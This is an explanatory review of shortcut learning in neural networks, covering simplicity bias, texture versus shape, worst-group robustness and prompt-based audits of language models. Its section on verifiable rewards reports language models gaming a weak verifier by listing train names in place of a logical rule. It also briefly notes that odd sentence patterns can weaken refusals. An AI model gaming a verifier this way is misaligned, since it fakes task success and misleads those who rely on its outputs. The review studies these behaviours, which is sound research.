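Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 binary digits to test whether a network would rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable hard one. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first half of the string. The hard feature, in the second half, required computing whether a sum was odd or even, which no single linear layer can do. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. They then tested each feature with the other made uninformative. The network relied more on the easy feature even when that feature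 matched the label only 80% of the time.

That network had just 256 training examples, however, and by the description-length account the preference might not survive with more.

### Learning both features

A network may also have to learn both an easy and a hard feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to do this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, with a separate output for each feature. In the basic experiment, the easy feature was the value of one input digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. A small fully connected network learned both and made no errors on new examples.

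The easy feature still predicted far more of the variation in the network's last hidden layer than the hard feature did. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, and it grew fastest while accuracy on the hard feature was improving most. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the examples formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature.

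The order of learning partly explains the gap. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a hard feature through many different intermediate results. When the team counted every pattern in the four relevant digits, not only the final odd-or-even answer, the gap disappeared in the networks that had learned the hard feature first.

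These results weaken the evidence from the experiments with colour, shape and texture. Hermann and Lampinen judged those networks by what a decoder could extract, but a feature can dominate a network's internal activity without being more important to its answers. The slab experiments and the tests with binary strings are stronger evidence because they changed the input and recorded the output. Lampinen and colleagues also report that the bias towards easy features can shift or reverse with some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task.

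### When an 85% feature competes with a 90% one

Hermann and colleagues, whose kernel theorem treats availability and predictivity as separate quantities, also ran experiments that vary the two independently. They first draw two numbers for each example, a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c. The sign of each one matches the label with a chosen probability, which is its predictivity. They then build an input with 100 coordinates:

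x = a_s·z_s·w_s + a_c·z_c·w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions, and a_s and a_c are the availability factors from the theorem. A large ratio a_s/a_c makes the shortcut feature stand out in the input without making it more informative.

Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable, because two imperfect clues are better than one. The team therefore compares each network with the best possible classifier. They present a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and record the answers ŷ, which are +1 or −1. Reliance on the shortcut is

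|average of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_c)|

Reliance equals +1 for a classifier that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's reliance.

In one condition, the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85, the core feature had 0.90, and the correlation between them within each class was 0.6. The optimal classifier would give the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut and get 90.7% of examples right. A classifier that used only the shortcut would get 85% right. When the shortcut was 64 times as available as the core feature, fully connected ReLU networks were clearly biased towards the shortcut, and the bias grew with the number of layers.

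Networks with nonlinear units (ReLU or tanh) also had a larger bias toward the shortcut than networks with linear units when both features had a predictivity of 0.90 and the shortcut was 32 times as available. This makes it less likely that the core feature was too faint for any network to find. But availability ratios of 32 and 64 are large, and these experiments don't measure how often real data contain such differences.

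Besides scaling a feature, Hermann and colleagues made it more available by enlarging the shape that carried it. They drew images of a circle and a square in which each shape's colour carried one feature. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, became more biased towards the circle's colour as the circle got bigger. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the bias remained even if the circle's colour was less reliable for predicting the label.

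The same may happen with the backgrounds of photographs, which usually cover more of the image than the object. The team tested this on pictures of land and water birds pasted onto land and water scenes. The bird had a predictivity of 0.99. As the background became a better predictor in the training data, accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell much more than it would have for an optimal classifier. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey made the network rely more on the bird, which is evidence that the background was also the more available feature.

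### More data and a harder feature

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, October 2026) suggests that, with enough examples, a network can favor a more predictive feature over one that is easier to learn. Each feature in the experiment is whether the number of ones among half the digits of a binary string is odd or even, with a hidden rule selecting the digits. Longer strings make the feature less available, and the amount of noise added to the labels determines its predictivity.

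Paren trained transformers and fully connected networks on data with two such features. One always had eight digits and a predictivity of 0.85, while the other had six to twelve digits and a predictivity between 0.5 and 1. With 80,000 or more training examples, both kinds of network used the better feature in every combination, which fits the description-length account.

It also limits what one can conclude from the noisy threshold experiment, where networks trained on 40,000 examples did not use 49 perfect features. Paren's two features are the same kind of problem at different lengths, whereas Shah and colleagues compared a threshold, which a network learns almost immediately, with a rule that has no linear relation to the label. A larger difference in difficulty may take more data to overcome, and in some cases more data may not be enough.

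Paren's other results support that caution. In one test, the training data contained five weak features with a predictivity of 0.6 and a single perfect one. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted about 99.9% of the training data but usually failed to learn the perfect feature when it had ten or more digits. When every training batch contained new examples, the fully connected networks did better, but the transformers often did worse because the greater variety slowed their training.

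When the data had a single noisy feature, transformers handled the noise better than fully connected networks but had more trouble with long strings. Paren does not present this as a fair comparison. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters, and the two kinds of network differed in learning rate and regularisation. Still, the result suggests that a ranking of easy and hard features for one architecture may not hold for another.

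### Texture and shape in photographs

In photographs, researchers have not planted the features, and the result can depend on which test they choose. The best-known case involves convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface pattern of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture belong to different categories, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories.

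Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with only 22.1% of ResNet-50's. For three other networks, the figure ranged from 17% to 43%. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the training task may be the reason, since small patches of an ImageNet photograph are often enough to identify its category. A network that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct category among its top five predictions for 70% of the images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on repainted photographs whose textures no longer predicted the category, most of its answers matched the shape instead.

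Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the test. The "texture" in the hybrid images also contains colour and bits of outline, and it fills the background as well as the object. Participants in the 2018 study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Most importantly, a network may follow the more prominent cue in a conflict without depending on that cue in normal images.

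Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the score on the original images.

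| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP, transformer version | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50's score fell far more with the finer shuffle than with the loss of texture, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. A modern training recipe more than doubled its score on the finer shuffle without changing the architecture. CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, had the results closest to people's.

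However, the shuffling was more severe than the smoothing. By the team's measurements on ImageNet photographs, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. The falls to 80% after smoothing and 28% after shuffling therefore cannot show which cue matters more. Shuffling also adds false edges between the pieces.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with many small bottles as a texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would treat the outline of each bottle as local shape. The findings themselves conflict less. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the large pieces of an image were in the wrong places, which fits the 2018 view that such networks rely less on an object's overall form than on small-scale detail. The later experiment casts doubt on the claim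 that this detail is texture.

Work by Burgert and colleagues also casts doubt on the idea that the bias comes from the architecture. ResNet-50 relied much more on texture when they trained it on satellite and aerial images, and it relied strongly on colour for most of the medical datasets. The network may sensibly be using whatever is informative in each kind of image. Nobody knows how well an optimal classifier could do on ImageNet with texture alone, so researchers can't calculate a shortcut bias there as Hermann and colleagues did for their synthetic data.

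Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the hybrid images. When convolutional networks could choose from all the ImageNet categories, they named the shape correctly in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. The usual score discards these answers. It is also the same for a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognises 80% and 20%.

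Kim and colleagues built a replacement set of 6,000 images, half from categories that people recognise by shape and half from categories that they recognise by texture. Convolutional networks averaged 46% for shape and 63% for texture. The new test measures how well a network can use each cue, not which cue it would follow if the two disagreed.

### Ease in a network that has already been trained

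Most of these experiments start from random weights, but a language model has already learned a great deal before it gets a new task. Earlier training can change which feature a network relies on. Shah and colleagues took a network that had learned seven-slab features and trained it further on data that also contained a threshold feature. The network still relied partly on the slabs but came to use the threshold as well. When they mixed its weights half and half with random ones before the further training, it ended up using only the threshold.

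To predict which features a large language model will favour, one would therefore need to measure how easy each feature is for the pretrained model, and the measures in these experiments do not transfer easily. Slabs and pixel areas have no obvious counterpart in a written question. Even with images, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, found that an existing measure barely registered changes in simplicity bias. It stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 as they strengthened the bias of a ResNet-50 version of CLIP in four steps by smoothing its activation functions. A new measure, which compares the model's sensitivity to coarse and fine detail in an image, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. But the new measure requires splitting the image into spatial frequencies, so it can't show whether repeating one letter is easier for a language model than ranking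 the options in a multiple-choice question.

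## Intervention experiments: what makes a network learn the intended rule

Researchers can also leave a shortcut in the data and change other aspects of training to find out when a network stops relying on it. They have varied the number of examples, the share of examples that contradict the shortcut, the network's size and how it earns reward.

### More examples, up to a point

Marty and colleagues tested their crossover formula on images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether each digit was below 5, and the team could give it three kinds of clue:

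- Shape is the intended feature. Flipping some of the labels makes it less reliable.
- Colour is the simple shortcut. In one environment green means low and red means high, and the other environment reverses the code. If one environment supplies 75% of the images, colour alone predicts 75% of the labels.
- The watermark is a pattern of 32 pixels along the right edge. Each environment has its own bank of patterns, so the watermark reveals which colour code applies. A network can use it only after memorising the patterns in both banks.

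The first test had no watermark, and shape was always right while colour was right 75% of the time. The network relied on colour when it had few examples and switched to shape when it had more. In the second test, the environments were equally large, which made colour useless on its own, and shape was right 85% of the time. Colour and watermark together always gave the correct label, but the network had to memorise 100 patterns to use them. It relied on shape on medium-sized datasets and switched to the watermark on larger ones.

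Marty and colleagues located each switch by shuffling one feature at a time across the test images and recording the drop in accuracy. The switch is the dataset size at which the drop for one feature overtakes the drop for the other. Across all their settings, the predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The points also lay close to the line where prediction and observation are equal, so the predictions had little constant error, which a high correlation alone would not show. The network switched to shape with less data when colours were less reliable, and it needed more data to switch away from shape when the bank of watermarks was larger.

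This is good evidence for the formula in small fully connected networks with random starting weights, the only kind the team trained. They suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn and so makes the switches happen earlier, but they did not test this.

The watermark, like the hospital's pneumonia rate, improves predictions on data similar to the training data but can mislead the model elsewhere. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, where relying on a non-causal feature can reduce in-distribution test error.

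### Counterexamples and the worst group

In many datasets the shortcut has exceptions, but too few to affect average accuracy much. The Waterbirds benchmark consists of photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Researchers divide such data into groups by label and shortcut feature and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

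*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds and used it to test group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. The paper also tested group DRO on CelebA, where the label is a celebrity's hair colour and the shortcut is gender, and on MultiNLI, where the label is the relation between two sentences and the shortcut is words such as "never" that are associated with contradiction. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

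| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, run to the end | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, run to the end | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Standard, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

A large network trained to the end fits nearly every example, including the exceptions, so no group has much loss left for group DRO to correct. Stopping early or penalizing large weights much more strongly prevents the perfect fit, and the two methods gave similar gains on the two image datasets. Neither helped much without group DRO, and both made standard training worse on the image datasets.

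A simpler method gives the rare groups more weight in the loss. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020) that this works badly in large networks. On CelebA, their narrowest network got 25.6% of the worst group wrong, while the widest ones got more than 60% wrong despite making no errors in training. They suggest this happens because a large network can follow the shortcut and memorise the exceptions. If the exceptions are rare and the intended feature is noisy, this takes less memorising than following the intended feature.

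Giving some examples extra weight does not remove that advantage. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, training with or without example weights leads to the same boundary, the one with the largest margin. Discarding examples until all the groups are equally large removes the advantage, because the shortcut then fails as often as it works. A large network trained this way on only 3.4% of the CelebA data misclassified 15.1% of the worst group.

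In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared the methods on four benchmarks, tuning each method equally. Average worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for standard training, 78.8% for discarding examples and 80.5% for group DRO, whose lead came mainly from MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, standard training reached 85.5%, far above the 60.0% in the 2019 experiment. One likely reason is that the team chose the training settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on separate validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points for every method. Some of the gains credited to special training methods may therefore come from knowing the groups when choosing which network to keep.

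### Features a network has learned but does not use

A network that fails on the worst group may still have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird's background matched its type. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

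The last layer of such a network computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small set of images with groups of equal size. On the standard Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. This is stronger evidence than showing that a decoder can extract a feature, because the retrained network uses that feature to classify images.

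The Waterbirds network had already trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned about birds there. The team also trained networks from random weights on images that join a simple digit to a harder picture, including the pairs of digits and photographs that Shah and colleagues had used. When the digit always matched the label, the networks got every example in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still recover the harder feature when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably when it was a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in only 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover even the cars and trucks. These few exceptions were enough for the network to learn the harder feature, even when it still relied on the digit.

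Retraining only the last layer was also less effective for ImageNet networks. Doing so on repainted photographs raised the share of shape-based answers from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found further limits when they applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had coloured patches stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94% to 78%. Some units in the network responded to the lesion in photographs without a patch and to the patch in photographs with one. Retraining the last layer can change the weight given to such a unit but cannot separate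 its two signals. Le and colleagues identified these units from activation maps, which they say may not be fully accurate.

Others had reported that retraining the last layer helps even on held-out data with the same imbalance as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) controlled the balance of both datasets and found that retraining brought significant gains only if the held-out data were better balanced. This did not support their initial hypothesis that the two-stage procedure itself favours a more robust classifier. Two methods that seemed to work without group labels improved the balance indirectly, one by equalising the classes and the other by giving more weight to examples that the first network found hard. So even a network that has learned the intended feature needs counterexamples before it uses that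 feature, but only the last layer has to be trained on them.

### When balanced data fail

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, July 2026) reports a case where balanced training data is the worst choice. Chou and Hoang gave small transformers sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The intended rule is whether the sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even. The spurious ratio is the share of training examples in which the two agree, so at 50% the shortcut is no better than guessing.

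They trained each kind of network 30 times from random starts, or seeds, and tested it on 2,048 sequences where the shortcut always gives the wrong answer. A run counted as a success if the network got all 2,048 right at any single checkpoint.

| Network | 50% ratio | 70% ratio | 90% ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
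| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Two-layer networks found the intended rule more often when the shortcut was more reliable, and the same happened when the shortcut was the first number in the sequence. In another version of the task, the label was the remainder after dividing the sum by three, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Success there depended on how far the shortcut's accuracy was from chance, in either direction. With the first number as the shortcut, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right 15% of the time, in none at 33%, and in 90% at 50%.

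Chou and Hoang explain this by what they call shortcut saturation. Suppose a network follows only the shortcut, and is 90% confident because the shortcut is right 90% of the time. By the logistic-loss formula behind gradient starvation, an example's pull on the output is then 0.1 where the shortcut is right and 0.9 where it is wrong, so each exception pulls nine times as hard. For a spurious ratio r, the factor is

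r / (1 − r)

At 50% the factor is 1, so the exceptions have no advantage. At 90%, they argue, the exceptions' strong influence can lead the network to develop a second mechanism that computes the sum, if it has enough capacity.

The measured gradients fit the first half of this account. At a ratio of 90%, the gradient from exceptions was 8.8 times as large as that from other examples in the one-layer, one-head network, and 16.8 times as large on average in the two-layer, two-head network. But the one-layer network never escaped the shortcut, so amplification alone is not enough. This may be because the other examples are nine times as numerous, so their combined effect on the shortcut cancels that of the exceptions, even though each exception's gradient is about nine times as large.

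The second half is less certain. Chou and Hoang call their evidence correlational because they observed the gradients and attention patterns without manipulating them. Successful two-layer, two-head networks ended with 22% of their attention on the largest number, compared with 62% in unsuccessful ones. The lower share could be a cause of success or a result of it, and so could the larger gradient ratio. Chou and Hoang think the change of mechanism may itself increase that ratio.

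The failures at 50% cannot be cases of shortcut learning, because the shortcut predicts nothing at that ratio. The networks failed to learn a hard rule. An uneven ratio may help because the shortcut is part of the intended rule in this task. Whether a sum is odd depends on the largest number and on the sum of the other four, so a network that has learned the shortcut has already computed part of the answer. This overlap is missing when a network uses a lake in the background to recognise a duck.

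Two other results suggest that balanced data work when the network can learn the intended feature without help. When Chou and Hoang made the task easier by using numbers from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head network succeeded in all ten runs at every ratio, including 50%. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment, training on balanced Waterbirds data gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 73.8% when 95% of the backgrounds matched. Chou and Hoang did not test group DRO, reweighting or the removal of examples, so we can't tell from their study how imbalance compares with those methods.

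With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs reached a perfect score at a ratio of 90%, but 15 of those 21 later fell back to the shortcut.

### Capacity to learn the alternative

The table suggests that exceptions to a shortcut help only a network with enough capacity to learn a better rule. The one-layer networks can compute the intended rule, since the one-head version found it in 10 of 30 runs at a ratio of 50%. At 90%, it learned the shortcut instead and kept using it for all 15,000 passes through the data.

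Chou and Hoang suggest that the shortcut and the intended rule compete for the same parameters within a single layer, but that a second layer can learn the intended rule while the first keeps the shortcut. A second head may help in the same way. In two-layer networks at a ratio of 90%, the first head that contributed to the intended rule appeared after about 960 passes on average with two heads per layer, and about 3,200 with one.

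Depth did not help on every task. When the label was the remainder after division by three and the shortcut was the largest number, the one-layer, one-head network succeeded in 50% of runs at a ratio of 50%. No two-layer network succeeded in more than 27% of runs at any ratio. Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal.

More capacity can also make things worse, as in the CelebA experiment where wider networks memorised the exceptions.

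### Rewards that the shortcut cannot earn

Classifiers learn from labels, but developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The model produces answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. If a program, called the verifier, checks the answers, the method is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A shortcut in RLVR can be any kind of answer that passes the verifier without the model doing the task.

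*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles about trains. The model reads descriptions of several trains, with details such as the colours of their cars, and is told which go east and which go west. It must write a logical rule that explains the difference, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. A verifier that only checks the directions will also accept a list of the eastbound trains by name, which contains no rule and doesn't help predict where a new train will go.

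Isomorphic perturbation testing detects shortcuts using only the model's answer. The test renames every train and car, so that "train0" might become "t1", but leaves the colours and other properties unchanged. The new puzzle is logically equivalent to the original, so a real rule still works on it, but a list of the old names fails. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one.

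Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Hardest 250 puzzles solved | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 |
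| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Most shortcuts occurred on the harder half of the puzzles. Some were plain lists, while others had the form of a rule but named individual cars, in effect saying that a train goes east if it has this car, or that car, and so on. Difficulty alone does not explain the shortcuts, since GPT-4o solved almost none of the hardest puzzles but never gave a list.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. Every model that took shortcuts had this training, if they are right to presume that OpenAI used it for the GPT-5 models. But OLMo-3 32B and its 7B version, which certainly had RLVR training, took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts at higher effort, but it also solved more puzzles without shortcuts.

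These counts describe strategies that models use while answering a prompt. To test whether training can create such a strategy, the team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the verifier that checks only the directions, and the other using a verifier that checks the answer on the renamed puzzle. They scored both copies with both verifiers, out of 10 points.

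In the first copy, the scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original puzzles kept rising while the score on the renamed ones levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. Only the verifier differed between the copies, so this is direct evidence that a weak verifier can cause a model to learn a shortcut, although it comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle.

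Renaming the trains resembles equalising the groups in Waterbirds, because both stop the shortcut from satisfying the training objective. When rare examples are given extra weight instead, a large network can still satisfy the objective by memorising those examples. Designing the verifier required knowing which shortcut to block, since renaming would not catch a false rule about colours that happened to fit every train in a puzzle.

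### Conditions for giving up a shortcut

Taken together, the experiments point to five conditions, though no single experiment tested them all:

- The dataset has to be large enough for the better predictions of the intended rule to outweigh its complexity, but small enough to keep a more complex, unreliable rule out of reach. Marty and colleagues' coloured digits showed both limits.
- The training data need counterexamples that the network cannot simply memorise. On CelebA, large networks did well on the worst group when the researchers equalised the groups, and badly when they only gave rare groups more weight.
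- The network has to be able to learn the intended rule even after it has found the shortcut. In Chou and Hoang's task with odd and even sums, two-layer networks often managed this at a ratio of 90% and one-layer networks almost never did.
- The layers that produce the answer have to give the intended feature enough weight. Kirichenko and colleagues achieved this on Waterbirds by retraining only the last layer on balanced data.
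- The shortcut must not earn the full reward. In Helff and colleagues' training runs, the gap between the two scores opened only under the verifier that accepted lists of names.

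## Audits of trained language models

Outsiders usually can't retrain a finished language model, and the developers of most commercial models don't publish the training data. They can still change the prompt, and if they alter a detail that should not matter and the answer changes, the model relies on that detail. Researchers have used this method to test whether models rely on word overlap, sentence patterns, the order of the answer options and claims about what an expert answered.

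### Shared words

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or neither (neutral). A hypothesis that repeats the premise's words often does follow from it, so a model can score well by looking for repeated words. HANS, a dataset that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, separates this heuristic from the meaning of the sentences. It covers three versions:

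- In lexical overlap, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not imply "The actor encouraged the lawyer".
- In the subsequence version, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" does not imply that the senators contacted them.
- In the constituent version, the hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise. "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" does not imply that the student waited.

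Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, combined HANS with three other tests into the Shortcut Suite and ran eight language models on it. They started from 3,000 ordinary pairs from MultiNLI. The negation test adds an irrelevant true statement, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis. The position test repeats a phrase such as "and red is red" five times at the start or end of a sentence. For the style test, a program rewrote the premises in biblical English. The negation and position changes don't affect the correct label, but the style rewriting may have altered some meanings.

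The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the models. "Reasoning" means the prompt told the model to write out its analysis before answering.

| Model | Ordinary pairs | Constituent, follows | Constituent, does not follow | Negation | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 96.7 | 80.0 | 54.3 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4, reasoning | 81.3 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 58.3 | 75.2 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 77.9 | 47.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 |
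| Gemini-Pro, reasoning | 72.7 | 74.9 | 58.9 | 65.2 | 58.2 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54.3 | 95.9 | 0.8 | 54.6 | 55.4 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, reasoning | 56.3 | 53.9 | 41.7 | 49.2 | 52.0 |

Adding an irrelevant remark about colours lowered GPT-4's score by 31 points, and the model answered "contradiction" more often. Negative words are also correlated with contradiction in MultiNLI's examples, so this is probably a shortcut in the strict sense.

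The LLaMA2 result is harder to interpret because the model may have been biased towards answering "entailment", with the repeated clause having little effect. A model that always answered "entailment" would score 100% in one constituent column and 0% in the other, and LLaMA2-Chat-13B came close to that. It also tended to answer "entailment" on the ordinary pairs. ChatGLM3-6B is an even clearer case, as it scored exactly 100% and 0% on all three HANS tests when the prompt included three worked examples.

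Written reasoning removed LLaMA2-Chat-13B's preference for one label on the constituent test but did not make the model better at the task. Its accuracy rose 40.9 points on pairs where the hypothesis does not follow and fell 42 points on pairs where the hypothesis does follow. The two kinds were equally common, so overall accuracy stayed at about 48%. Yuan and colleagues cite the 40.9-point gain in concluding that written reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. GPT-4's overall accuracy on the constituent test rose from 88% to 95%, but on the subsequence test its accuracy on pairs where the hypothesis does not follow fell from 73.5% to 61.3%.

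Their finding that larger models rely more on shortcuts also depends on the prompt. With worked examples in the prompt, accuracy on the non-entailed constituent pairs fell from 33.1% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 to 12.1% for the 13-billion version and 1.6% for the 70-billion version. Without examples, the 70-billion version did best of the three, at 34.9%.

The models in the table date from 2023, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems. More recent audits include newer models but have mostly looked for other cues.

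### Sentence patterns

A model can also learn to associate a grammatical pattern with a topic. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are frequent sequences of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" follows the sequence adverb, verb, name, verb. If most geography questions in the training data have this form, a model could use it to work out what kind of answer to give.

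The team first tested whether models can learn such a link. They further trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 statements of facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place belongs to or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern. The wording was always neutral, roughly "X has an association with Y", so that no word would reveal the kind of fact.

They then tested the models with five versions of each prompt. Some versions keep the pattern but destroy the meaning, and one does the reverse. They also put facts into another subject's pattern, for example a place and its country into the pattern for genres. The examples below use the Paris question for illustration, and the last two columns give the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy in per cent.

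| Version | Example | Keeps pattern | Keeps meaning | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes | 84 | 50 |

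Replacing words with their opposites made no difference as long as the usual pattern was kept. Using another subject's pattern lowered performance by 37 to 54 points in the first three versions, across all three model sizes. The larger models depended on the pattern at least as much as the smaller ones.

The row for random words fits less well. These prompts have the right sequence of parts of speech, so by the team's own criteria a model that relies on the sequence should still answer correctly, but accuracy was only 13%. The models probably relied on the sequence together with particular words that the antonym version leaves in place.

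The neutral wording also limits the conclusion. "Paris has an association with" could end with France, Europe or many other things, and only the pattern indicates which ending was used in training. So the experiment shows that a model can tie a pattern to a subject, but not that it would choose the pattern over the meaning if either alone gave the answer.

Shaib and colleagues tested models already in use on FlanV2, a collection of training tasks that each come with a fixed set of templates. They could not see which templates a closed model had trained on, so they inferred this from its answers. They counted a template as familiar for an item if the model answered the item correctly with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. After they replaced words with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on a task that involves judging the mood of short messages was 85% with familiar templates and 48% with unfamiliar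 ones. GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% and 36%, and Llama-4-Maverick's was 33% with both.

This way of sorting templates can produce a gap by itself, because a model that has just failed an item with one wording will probably fail it with a near-identical wording too, whatever the cause. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they cannot confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2, as OLMo-2 was. They did not test reasoning models. They found that an unfamiliar sentence pattern can make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

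### The order of the options

Multiple-choice questions contain two further cues, the letters of the options and their order. A model may pick the letter B, or whichever option comes first, too often, and this can be invisible in the total score. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of four-option questions and picks B for the rest. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, it gets 100% on questions where B is correct and 60% on the others, for a total of 70%. A model that can solve just as many questions and spreads its guesses evenly also gets 70%. Auditors therefore move the correct option between positions and compare the accuracy at each.

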